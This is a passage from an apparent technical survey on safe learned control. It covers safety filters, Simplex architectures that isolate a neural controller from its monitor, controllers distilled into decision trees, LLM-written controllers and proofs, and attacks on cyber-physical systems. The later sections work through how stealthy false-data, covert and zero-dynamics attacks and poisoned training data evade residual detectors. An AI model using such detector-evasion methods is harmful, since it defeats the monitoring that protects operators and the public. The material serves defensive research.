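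Dwell times are partly meant to prevent chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the filter and the learned controller. At the edge of the safe set, a car might alternate between braking under the filter and accelerating under the learned controller ten times a second. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that chattering reduces performance and wears out actuators. The theorem about perfect filters does not rule out chattering, because overrides carry no penalty unless the designer adds one to the reward.

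Some designs avoid abrupt switches by blending the two commands, with more weight on the backup as the system nears danger. But a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller would steer left around an obstacle and the other right, their average goes straight into it. This makes blended designs harder to prove safe, and a designer may have to give weight to the backup earlier than necessary.

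### Enlarging the certified region

A designer can often extend a small safe set by simulating the backup, as *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) describes. If the backup drives the plant from some state into the small set without a failure on the way, that state is recoverable too. For the braking car, the small set could contain only states where the car is stationary. Simulating the brakes from every other state then recovers the full rule, d ≥ v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle.

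*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that use this idea. One turns the larger set into a barrier condition on each command. The other two simulate a candidate path in which the high-performance controller acts first and the backup follows, and they accept the path only if it ends safely. A filter can also store the safe continuation that came with the last accepted command and follow it if it finds no new one in the next step. The safety proof in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) relies on this fallback.

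Jäger and colleagues (2026) applied several such improvements to a path-following robot, this time with regulated pure pursuit as the backup. They first proved that the backup converges from every state in a small ellipse around the path. A verifier then divided the surrounding states into cells and used reachable sets to certify each cell from which the robot enters the ellipse while staying within 1 m of the path. This took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop.

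The result depends on how sharply the path bends, so the calculation was repeated for separate ranges of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor combines only the ranges that apply to the path ahead, so a robot on a gentle bend no longer has to meet the conditions for the sharpest one. The monitor also returns control as soon as the robot enters the ellipse, so it needs no fixed dwell time.

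Finally, they used two backups. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner. In 1,000 simulated runs per set-up, they reversed the high-performance controller's steering for three seconds. With both backups, the robot drifted 0.439 m from the path on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.406 m with only the slower backup and 0.392 m with only the faster one. Recovery took 2.5 s on average and at most 4.4 s. The robot stayed within 1 m of the path in every run.

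Allowing 8 to 12% more drift is a modest gain, and some of it disappeared on real hardware. The proof assumed a simple model without wheel slip or motor delays. In that model, predicting one control period (0.05 s) ahead was enough, but the same setting let the real robot stray by up to 11.4 m. With a prediction of ten periods, each backup alone kept the robot within 1 m, but the combination exceeded that limit three times. Only 15 periods worked for every set-up, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m. A longer prediction makes the monitor intervene earlier, which removes some of the freedom that the larger region had provided. The designers also chose the number of periods by experiment, so the proof does not fully cover the real robot.

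The safeguard, predicting 12 periods ahead, then protected a neural network that had learned from human driving. In three runs on an urban test track, the safeguard intervened about once per run, for around a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. Jäger and colleagues do not give average speeds, so it is unclear how much of the speed lost in their earlier study the new design would recover.

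Giving a safeguard more information can also make it less cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car whose safety layer detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The detection method is proven to find every obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. In an earlier design, the safety layer had no lane information, so it also braked for obstacles beside the car's path. In the new design, it uses the learned system's estimate of the lanes and releases the throttle instead of braking for an obstacle in the next lane.

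In a test with an obstacle close to the car's lane, the earlier design completed one route in ten and the new design completed seven in ten, without collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane and the learned system failed to detect it, both designs stopped in all ten runs, while the learned system on its own crashed every time.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is sound if neither the output nor the component that the safety layer protects depends on the other's results. For example, a safety layer that protects an obstacle detector can use lane estimates, but not the output of an earlier processing stage that feeds the detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and its safeguard.

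The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move and that the lane estimates are correct. If the lane estimates and the detector fail together, the new design is riskier than the old one. If each fault has a 50% chance of affecting the next component, the chance of a system failure is 50% with the old design, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with no safety layer. These joint failures may not be rare, because in these experiments one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or dirt could corrupt both at once.

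### Keeping the two controllers apart

The safety proof assumes that the learned controller can affect the plant only by proposing commands. If both controllers run on the same operating system, a crash or a successful attack on the learned controller could also disable the monitor. Neural networks make this more likely because they usually depend on large software libraries that were not written to safety standards.

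Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, separate the neural network from its safeguard with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs in a "rich" domain with a full version of Linux. A "safe" domain contains the monitor, the backup, the sensors that safety depends on and all access to the motors. The network receives measurements through one channel and returns proposed commands through another, so it cannot move the motors directly.

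The first test of the design used an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motorised arm has to keep upright. The monitor checks every 2 ms whether the state x satisfies xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix that describes an ellipsoid inside the backup's recovery region. If not, the backup takes over until xᵀPx falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the system from switching rapidly back and forth between controllers. The monitor also switches to the backup when the network's command arrives late. The slowest of 10,000 commands took 3.98 ms, barely within the 4 ms control period, so timing faults are a realistic concern.

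The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its safe domain limits the speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s closer in, and stops the rover at an even shorter distance. To simulate an attack through the rich domain's internet connection, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The rover began to weave between the walls, but the safe domain capped its speed, and it finished the course without a collision.

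The same mechanism serves both safety and security because the safe domain does not have to distinguish between bad commands caused by a training error, a software fault or an intruder. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating a controller's capability from its authority, and proposes the same arrangement for systems that include language models, which are far too large for current verifiers.

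The evidence from these two machines falls short of a guarantee. Nesti and colleagues set the rover's distance limits by experiment. On the pendulum, the monitor checked only the current state, although they acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next one. The attack, which doubled a speed command, was also mild and did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor.

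Isolation also has engineering drawbacks. The rover's safe domain needed two processor cores, and the team had to divide the sensors and ports between the domains, which made testing harder. However, a message's round trip between the domains took at most 10 microseconds in more than 99% of cases, which is negligible for a rover that acts every 100 ms.

The design does not protect against false measurements, because the monitor relies on the rover's lidar. An intruder in the rich domain can also keep triggering the backup, which leaves the rover safe but unable to do its job.

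## Are interpretable controllers worse, and are they easier to verify?

A designer can add a safeguard to a network that is too large to verify, or replace the network with a controller simple enough for a person to follow and verify that instead. On tasks with few inputs, the replacement often performs about as well as the network, but on a simulated walking robot a decision tree earned less than half the network's reward. Small interpretable controllers are usually quick to verify, mainly because they are small.

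### Trees, formulas and programs

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each question compares one measurement with a threshold, and each path ends at a leaf that specifies a command. In cruise control, the first question might be whether the car ahead is less than 60 m away, and the next whether the gap is closing. An oblique tree compares weighted sums of several measurements with thresholds, so it can be smaller, but each question is harder to interpret. A rule list expresses similar logic as a sequence of if-then rules, and the first one that applies determines the command.

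A controller can also be a short formula, like PID. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that drives a car out of a valley. It uses nine numbers to compute three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, one for each possible command, and picks the command with the highest sum. A small program can combine such formulas with yes-or-no questions about the system's state.

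Researchers have no agreed measure of how interpretable a controller is. Kohler and colleagues rewrote every controller as plain Python, one operation at a time, and measured its running time and size in bytes. These measures can conflict. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches a command after only ten questions but contains 1,023, so a person could check one decision in a minute without understanding the whole tree.

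### Distilling a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning improves a network through many small changes to its weights. Decision trees are harder to train this way because changing one question in a tree can change its behavior abruptly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used an existing method to train a tree directly to balance a pole on a cart. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree had reached a reward of 104 out of 200. The paper's own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then copies its behavior into a tree, a process known as distillation.

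The simplest way to distill a network is to record its commands in the states it visits and fit a tree to the records. This often fails, because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. For example, if the network always keeps a car in the middle of its lane, the records don't show how to steer back there. If the tree gives the wrong command in 1% of the recorded states, and mistakes have no further effect, it gives two wrong commands on average over 200 steps. If the first mistake instead takes the plant into unfamiliar states where every later command is also wrong, the average is 114.

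VIPER avoids this problem in five steps:

1. Run the network and record each state with the network's command.
2. Draw a training set from the records, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have commanded in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

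Running the copy and asking the teacher for corrections comes from an older algorithm, DAgger. In tests by Kohler and colleagues, DAgger produced better controllers than plain imitation on both classic control problems and simulated robots. VIPER's addition is the weighting in step 2. A state x has the weight

V(x) − min over u of Q(x, u),

where V(x) is the reward the network can expect from x, and Q(x, u) is the reward if the first command is u and the network then takes over. When the pole is upright, even the worst push costs little, because the network can correct it. When the pole is about to fall, a wrong push forfeits all the remaining reward. The weighting makes the tree most accurate in states like the second.

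VIPER also produces smaller trees than DAgger. For a perfect score of 21 in the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127, about a sixth as many as for 21. Even these trees are larger than necessary for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the distilled controller performs poorly if a tree cannot approximate the network well.

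### Where the performance gap is small and where it is large

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table gives the average reward per run for seven of them.

| Task | Inputs | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving out of a valley | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
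| Landing a spacecraft, engines on or off | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Landing a spacecraft, variable thrust | 8 | 262 | 236 |
| Swimming robot | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Running robot | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The gap between the tree and its teacher network is small or absent in the first five tasks. In one landing task the tree did better than the network, but the network itself fell short of the reward of 200 at which the task counts as solved. In the two tasks with 17 inputs, the tree's reward was lower than the network's by 44% on the running robot and 54% on the walking one.

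Ringer and Tokic attribute the large gaps to the limit on leaves. A tree whose leaves hold fixed commands can only approximate a smooth rule in steps. To copy u = −x to within 0.1 for x between −1 and 1, it needs ten leaves. If a command depends on six variables and each needs ten intervals, the tree needs a million leaves, whereas a linear formula would need six numbers. The swimming robot shows that a tree does not always need so many leaves.

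An older result supports this explanation. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues distilled a controller for the running robot into a tree with 9,757 nodes, which earned 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a gap of only 4%. But their network was much weaker than the 2026 network and earned less than even the 2026 tree, although the two studies may have used different versions of the task. The gap therefore depends on both how good the network is and how large the tree is allowed to grow.

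Kohler and colleagues tested this more broadly by distilling networks into about 40,000 trees, linear formulas and small networks. The copies almost always matched the original networks on classic control problems, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. No type of controller was best on every task. A small network offered the best combination of reward and simplicity for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. No copy solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs, but a larger search might have found one that did, because the study included only about 400 controllers for Atari games and its trees were much smaller than Ringer and Tokic's.

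The Atari inputs were lists of objects and their positions, which other software had extracted from the images. A tree that worked on raw pixels would have to test the brightness of individual points, which would explain very little to a reader. On a real car, a neural network would usually find the objects, so even a readable controller would depend on a component that people cannot interpret.

Ringer and Tokic simplified their trees further. Their best method removes the nodes the controller uses least, tests the result, and undoes the removal if the reward has fallen too far. Six leaves were enough to balance the pole. For landing with variable thrust, reducing the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the reward from 237 to 206, which still counts as solving the task.

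This kind of pruning is risky for a safety-critical controller, because the branches it uses least may be the ones that handle emergencies. A branch that prevents a crash once in 10,000 runs would probably look useless in a test of 100 runs. A designer who prunes a tree should verify it afterwards, even if its average reward has not changed.

### Is the cost of interpretability a myth?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that using interpretable models often involves no loss of accuracy. Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, write that modern algorithms can find sparse trees and rule sets about as accurate as black-box models. They also reject the usual alternative of explaining a black box's decisions afterwards, because such explanations can be incomplete or misleading.

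Part of this argument also applies to control. Bastani and colleagues build on earlier research suggesting that neural networks perform well because they are easy to train, even when a simpler model could represent the same behavior. If so, a designer can train a network to find a good strategy and then store that strategy in a decision tree. Simplicity can also help a controller handle new situations, which may be why some small controllers did better than larger ones.

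Rudin and two co-authors published a proof in 2022 that a small oblique tree can solve certain mazes optimally. Kohler and colleagues object that a small oblique tree is not necessarily interpretable, since each of its tests may combine many measurements. The proof also shows only that a good tree exists, and finding one can be much harder.

Zhong and colleagues study decisions such as loan approvals, where the inputs already have clear meanings, such as income and age, and each decision is independent of the others. A controller's commands affect its own later inputs, so small inaccuracies can accumulate. On current evidence, making a controller interpretable often doesn't reduce its performance on tasks with few inputs. It did for the walking robot, at least with trees of that size, but a different kind of interpretable controller might do better.

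### Does readable mean provable?

A tree divides the states into regions and issues one command in each, which can make a proof very short. Take again the plant from the Lyapunov example, x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), and a tree with three leaves:

| Current state | Command | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 < x ≤ 2 | −1 | between −0.25 and 2 |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0 | between −0.75 and 0.75 |
| −2 ≤ x < −0.5 | 1 | between −2 and 0.25 |

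Every next state lies between −2 and 2, so the plant stays in that range forever. However, the tree controls the plant less well than the two-neuron network in that example. The network brings the plant to zero from any state strictly inside the range, while the tree leaves it moving between −0.75 and 0.75.

Bastani and colleagues proved several properties of distilled trees in seconds.

| Task | Property | Time |
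|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, 31 nodes | never misses the ball, after a repair | under 5 s |
| Moving cart with a pole | pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Stationary cart with a pole, 3 nodes | pole returns to upright from a small region | 3.9 s |
| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | command stays the same under small changes to one state | under 3 s |

The Pong proof failed at first because the verifier found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball near the edge of the screen. Distillation had introduced this mistake, since the original network did not make it. Bastani and colleagues found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad command and added one question at the top of the tree to correct it. Such simple repairs are a practical advantage of readable controllers, since engineers can rarely fix a network by editing a single weight.

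The pole proofs show why a simple controller is not enough to make verification easy. The equations for a pole on a cart are nonlinear, and Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation in one proof and a polynomial one in the other. Neither proof accounts for the approximation error, and the first covers only ten of the task's 200 steps. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for the 9,757-node tree that controls the running robot.

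Proofs take longer for larger trees. For the 7,967-node Pong tree from DAgger, checking one state took 36 to 40 seconds, about 13 times as long as for the 769-node tree. In a closed loop, the set of possible states can also spread over many leaves with different commands. The verifier must then follow each part separately, much as it does when a network's neurons could be on or off.

In 2018, trees were clearly faster to verify than networks. On the same five Pong states, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to verify a network on four of them and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Network verifiers have since become much faster. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP round, one tool verified the cruise control network in 0.12 seconds. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but these times suggest that a small network can now be as quick to verify as a small tree. Kohler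 and colleagues timed proofs only for networks, because verifying trees requires different software, and found that smaller networks were faster to verify.

A controller can be well suited to proofs without being readable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers made of logic circuits. These round their measurements, which divides the states into a finite number of cells, and issue one fixed command in each cell. A verifier can therefore treat a cell like a leaf of a decision tree, although a person looking at the circuit would see only tables of zeros and ones.

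When a proof fails, Kresse and colleagues' method searches for a safer command in the cell where the danger appears. If no command helps, it moves back one step and tries again, since a car already too close to an obstacle should have braked earlier. The repair leaves the commands in all other cells unchanged. The method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a simulated car without anyone needing to understand the circuits.

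Another approach is to make the specification readable instead of the controller, so that an engineer has to understand only the specification. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes a specification that lists the possible situations and the commands that are safe in each. A theorem prover shows that any controller that keeps to this list will keep the modelled plant safe for unlimited time. A separate verifier then checks that the neural network keeps to the list.

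A proof about a readable copy of a neural network does not automatically apply to the network itself. Shi and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the linear substitutes in their testing tool do not match the networks exactly. A designer who wants to rely on a proof about the copy has to install the copy instead of the network and accept its performance.

### Controllers written by language models

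Language models can produce readable controllers without distillation by writing them as code. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote Python controllers, which improved over several attempts. For Atari games, the model saw a record of each attempt and its score, then revised the program. Its first programs for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, and the paddle often arrived late. The model then changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and made the paddle follow it more closely, and the score rose from −8 to +18.

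Ahmed and colleagues compared the programs with networks trained for 20 million steps by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The programs scored higher on three of six games and lower on the other three. Most of them needed fewer than 60,000 steps of practice. The programs took 11 microseconds to choose a command, compared with 77 for the network. The scores come from the best episode in each run, so they do not show how often the controllers fail.

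For simulated robots, the language model wrote formulas for useful quantities such as body posture, and a random search found how strongly each should affect each joint. The controller for the running robot scored 3,959 points, less than Ringer and Tokic's tree. A program for a humanoid scored 473 points while moving slightly backwards, because the task gives points just for staying upright. Ahmed and colleagues did not test the method on images and suggest that controllers that plan ahead may be better for tasks that require long-term prediction.

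*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write a 59-line program for landing a spacecraft. The program succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a PPO network, but its average reward was lower, at 144 against 214. Scores during the search came from ten attempts each, and if the success rates did too, the difference is a single landing. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also reports performance comparable to PPO on two standard tasks.

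Guo and colleagues print a simplified version of their program. A reader can see from the code that the main engine fires whenever the craft falls faster than a set speed, whatever its height. The program checks speed before tilt, so a craft falling fast on its side would fire its engine sideways. The code alone does not show whether the craft can reach that state, because that depends on how the craft moves. Guo and colleagues call such programs verifiable, but neither they nor Ahmed and colleagues report a proof that one is safe in closed loop.

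### What AI-written proofs change

AI can now write proofs about ordinary software on a very large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their total length. The same technology also works in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

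People don't need to read all 180 million lines, which would be impossible. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is wrong, so the language model's mistakes along the way don't matter. People do still need to read the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right specification and model. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

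The libraries came from a Google project that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs, for every input smaller than 64 MB. They show that the programs exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on a modelled processor and operating system.

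Control systems could benefit directly, because they run on software too. A crash in the monitor of a Simplex system could leave the plant without a safeguard, and a proof that the monitor never crashes would rule out that failure. Language models might also find suitable certificates for closed loops and write the proofs that theorem provers need. That could reduce the expert work needed to prove guarantees that hold without a time limit.

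Proving that control software is correct does not prove that the plant will behave safely. "The program does not crash" means the same thing for every software library, but engineers have to define safety separately for each machine. A processor's designers also specify exactly what each instruction does, while no manual gives the exact behavior of a tyre on a wet road. Claude could prove that a braking filter's code never crashes and always brakes at the specified distance, but if that distance assumes better grip than the road provides, the car will still hit the obstacle.

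## What does an attacker need to know about a control system?

Proofs about controllers and safeguards usually assume that measurements are accurate to within a stated limit. A dirty sensor can break that assumption, and so can an attacker. Some attacks require no knowledge of the plant, while others stay undetected only if the attacker knows its exact equations. An attacker who doesn't know the equations may be able to use recorded signals instead.

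### Three kinds of resource

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker by three resources: knowledge of the model, the ability to read signals and the ability to change them. The signals are measurements sent to the controller and commands sent to the actuators. The model covers the plant, the controller and the detector, a program that raises an alarm when the measurements don't fit the plant's expected behavior. The table lists the main theoretical classes of attack, with false data injection in the form that researchers study for power grids.

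| Attack | Model knowledge | Reads signals | Effect on signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | none | no | blocks them |
| Replay | none | yes | replaces readings with old ones |
| Bias injection | limited | no | adds a constant error |
| False data injection | how readings depend on the state | no | adds matching errors to several readings |
| Zero-dynamics | exact plant | no | changes commands |
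| Covert | plant, controller and detector | yes | changes commands and readings |

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while disturbing the plant by other means. Teixeira and colleagues classify one operating mode of Stuxnet, malware that targeted an industrial control system, as a replay attack. The attacker needs no model of the plant if they control every sensor. If they control only some sensors, they have to know enough about the plant to avoid disturbing anything the others measure.

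A zero-dynamics attacker with an exact model of the plant does not need to read any signals, because the attacker can predict what the sensors will show. Reading signals still helps when the plant is noisy. In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, Zhou and Hu (2026) derive the best attack for someone who fixes the false signal in advance and for someone who adapts it to observations. In their simulations, this difference in information changes how much damage an attacker can do at a given risk of detection.

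Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that much of the literature assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which is a useful worst case but often unrealistic. Even with full knowledge, an attacker who can change too few signals can't stay undetected. If an attacker falsifies only the speed reading of an electric motor, the operator can notice that the speed no longer fits the torque. In a standard model of a power network with five generators, an attacker had to corrupt between two and six components to leave no trace, depending on which generator was the target.

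### Why a wrong model gives an attacker away

The standard model of measurement in a power grid is

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x the state, e the measurement noise and H a matrix that says how each reading depends on the state. The operator computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, in the sense of least squares, and raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold.

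Suppose an attacker adds a false signal a = Hc, for some c of the attacker's choice. The false readings are exactly what the sensors would show if the state had changed by c, so the best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖,

which is the same as before. As *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) points out, the attacker can choose c freely, so the estimate can be wrong by any amount without an alarm.

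A grid with one state variable and two meters shows what happens when the attacker has the wrong H. The true matrix is H = (1, 2), so the second meter shows twice the state. Adding (1, 2) to the readings raises the estimate by 1 and adds nothing to the residual, which is the length of the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. An attacker who believes that H = (1, 1) adds (1, 1) instead. The estimate then rises by only 0.6, which explains (0.6, 1.2) of the false signal and leaves (0.4, −0.2) unexplained, a residual of about 0.45.

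A residual of 0.45 may be too small to trigger an alarm. If the threshold is 1 and there is no noise, the attacker can enlarge the false signal until the residual reaches 1. The table gives the largest estimation error each attacker can cause.

| False signal in proportion to | Residual | Largest undetected error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the true H | 0 | unlimited |
| (1, 1.8) | 0.09 | 10.3 |
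| (1, 1) | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| (1, 0), first meter only | 0.89 | 0.22 |

An approximate model is therefore very useful to an attacker. An attacker who is 10% wrong about the second meter can do almost eight times as much damage as one who is 50% wrong. *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) describes full knowledge of H as practically infeasible for an attacker, because H depends on the layout of the whole network and the electrical properties of every line. The table suggests that an attacker may not need full knowledge.

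The attacker needs to know about the grid here only because the second meter's reading can be checked against the first's. With a single meter, every false reading corresponds to some possible state, so an attacker who knows nothing about the grid can add any number to the reading without changing the residual.

### Attacks on a moving plant

When a plant changes over time, each measurement can also be checked against earlier measurements and commands. In a *covert attack*, the attacker defeats this check by adding a false command, calculating its effect on the measurements and subtracting that effect from the readings. For example, if a car's speed changes each second by exactly the commanded amount, an attacker can add 1 m/s to one command and subtract 1 m/s from every later speed reading. The readings still match the controller's commands, although the car is going faster than it should.

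Anand and colleagues call such attacks provably undetectable when the attacker knows the system perfectly, and the damage has no limit in theory. Teixeira and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the controller and the detector, but the cancellation uses only the plant model. Errors in that model show up in the readings. For example, if the attacker believes that the car carries out only 90% of each command, the reading is wrong by 0.1 m/s after one false command, and by 1 m/s after ten if the controller doesn't react.

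A *zero-dynamics attack* uses commands whose effects on the measurements cancel out. Suppose a sensor's reading depends on the latest command minus twice the one before it. An attacker who adds 0.001 to the first command and doubles the addition at every step changes the first reading by 0.001 and no later reading at all. After 20 doublings, the addition exceeds 1,000. If the attacker multiplies by 1.9 instead of 2, the effects no longer cancel, and after 20 steps the addition is about 376 and the reading is wrong by about 20.

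Many plants are not vulnerable to this attack. The plant's equations determine the factor by which the false command has to change, and if that factor is smaller than 1 in size, the attack dies away. Teixeira and colleagues point out that even an attack based on an exact model leaves a small trace at the start, like the 0.001 above, because the plant does not start in the state the attack requires.

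Whether an attack stays hidden also depends on what the operator knows. Anand and colleagues explain that if the operator knows the true plant model, an attacker with an uncertain model has to stay hidden under every plausible version of the plant. If the operator is uncertain too, an attack that fits the usual model may be enough, since the operator may put a small mismatch down to modelling error. An operator who improves the plant model therefore makes attacks easier to detect, even if the attacker's knowledge stays the same.

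### Recorded data as a substitute for the model

An attacker who can read a plant's signals may not need to know its equations beforehand, because the signals can reveal them. Suppose the plant is y′ = ay + bu, where y is the current reading, u the command and y′ the next reading, and the attacker doesn't know a or b. One record with y = 2, u = 1 and y′ = 2 gives 2a + b = 2, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. A second record with y = 2, u = 0 and y′ = 1 gives a = 0.5 and therefore b = 1.

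Willems' fundamental lemma, a theorem from 2005, extends this idea to any linear plant. If the recorded commands vary enough, every possible stretch of commands and readings is a weighted sum of recorded stretches. In *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025) use the lemma to compute, for each sensor or actuator, the smallest number of components an attacker must control to use that sensor or actuator without leaving any trace. They prove that recorded data give the same number as the model.

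In theory, an attacker needs little data. For a plant with n state variables and m commands, Shinohara and colleagues' condition requires at least (m + 1)·3n − 1 time steps. With twelve state variables and four commands, that is 179 steps, or about 18 seconds at ten samples per second. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) reports that n + (m + 1)L − 1 samples can be enough to predict the plant over stretches of L steps. For the same plant and stretches of twelve steps, that is 71 samples.

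Both results assume a linear plant and noise-free data, and real data rarely meet either condition. Engineers often treat an industrial process as linear near its normal operating point, but a racing drone or a walking robot is far from linear. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma with Large Noisy Fragmented Dataset* (Kiani and Lagoa, 2026) proposes a way to apply the lemma to noisy records, but the method needs many of them.

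The commands also have to vary. In the example, a plant that stays at y = 2 and u = 1 keeps producing the first record, so b remains unknown however long the attacker listens. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that attackers who only listen may have to wait a long time when a plant is mostly in a steady state. A simple controller that always sets u = −Ky causes a similar problem, because every record then satisfies y′ = (a − bK)y, and the attacker can learn a − bK but not a and b separately.

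### How long an attacker has to listen

Noise makes the attacker's model uncertain and gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyze an attacker who listens to a noisy linear plant, estimates its equations and then takes over, sending harmful commands to the plant and fake readings to the controller. The operator knows the true equations and checks whether each reading follows from the one before. Rangi et al. prove that the attacker's listening time has to grow roughly in proportion to how long the attack is to stay hidden.

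*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) gives an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success against plants with one state variable, whatever learning algorithm the attacker uses. It also proposes a defence in which the controller adds a carefully chosen signal to its commands.

One simulation by Rangi and colleagues shows how this defence works and how it worsens control. The plant is x′ = 1.1x + u + w, where u is the controller's command and w is random noise with a variance of 1. The operator raises an alarm if the variance of the prediction errors differs from 1 by more than 0.1. If the attacker's estimate of 1.1 is off by 0.2, the invented readings add 0.2² times their own variance to the variance of these errors. A controller that cancels 1.1x at every step keeps the readings' variance near 1, so the addition is 0.04 and there is no alarm. If the controller also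 adds random commands with a variance of 9, the readings' variance rises to about 10 and the addition to 0.4, which triggers the alarm.

The added signal worsens control, because the state varies ten times as much even when nobody is attacking. The attacker can also learn more about the plant when its signals vary more. In the simulations, however, the attacker's success rate fell as the added signal grew.

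Some attackers know the physics but not how the plant usually behaves. In *Learning requirements for stealth attacks*, Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2019) assume that the attacker knows the measurement matrix H exactly but has to estimate the statistics of the state from samples. The attack approaches the best possible one as the number of samples grows. By their formula, 3,000 samples of 30 state variables are enough to estimate the variance of any combination of the variables to within about 20% on average.

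### Attacks on the training data

Designers also use recorded data, both to train neural controllers and to compute simpler ones without a plant model. An attacker who can alter those records may not need access to the running system. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) proves that such an attacker can make the controller destabilize the plant without knowing what method the designer uses to compute the controller.

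An attacker who can alter the recorded data may not need to know which algorithm designs the controller. Suppose the true plant is x′ = 1.5x + u and the attacker reverses the sign of every recorded command. The recorded data then fit a false plant, x′ = 1.5x − u. A rule u = kx stabilizes this false plant only if k is between 0.5 and 2.5. On the true plant, any such rule multiplies the state by between 2 and 4 at every step. The true plant is therefore unstable under every linear rule that stabilizes the false one, whichever algorithm found the rule.

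The altered records also contain no evidence of tampering, since a plant with the opposite sign would have produced exactly the same numbers. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves more generally that no method can identify poisoned data with certainty from the data alone. The designer needs outside information, such as knowledge of a sufficiently long period when the records were free of attack. In the example, it would be enough to know which way the plant moves when the command is positive.

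### Small changes to a learned controller's inputs

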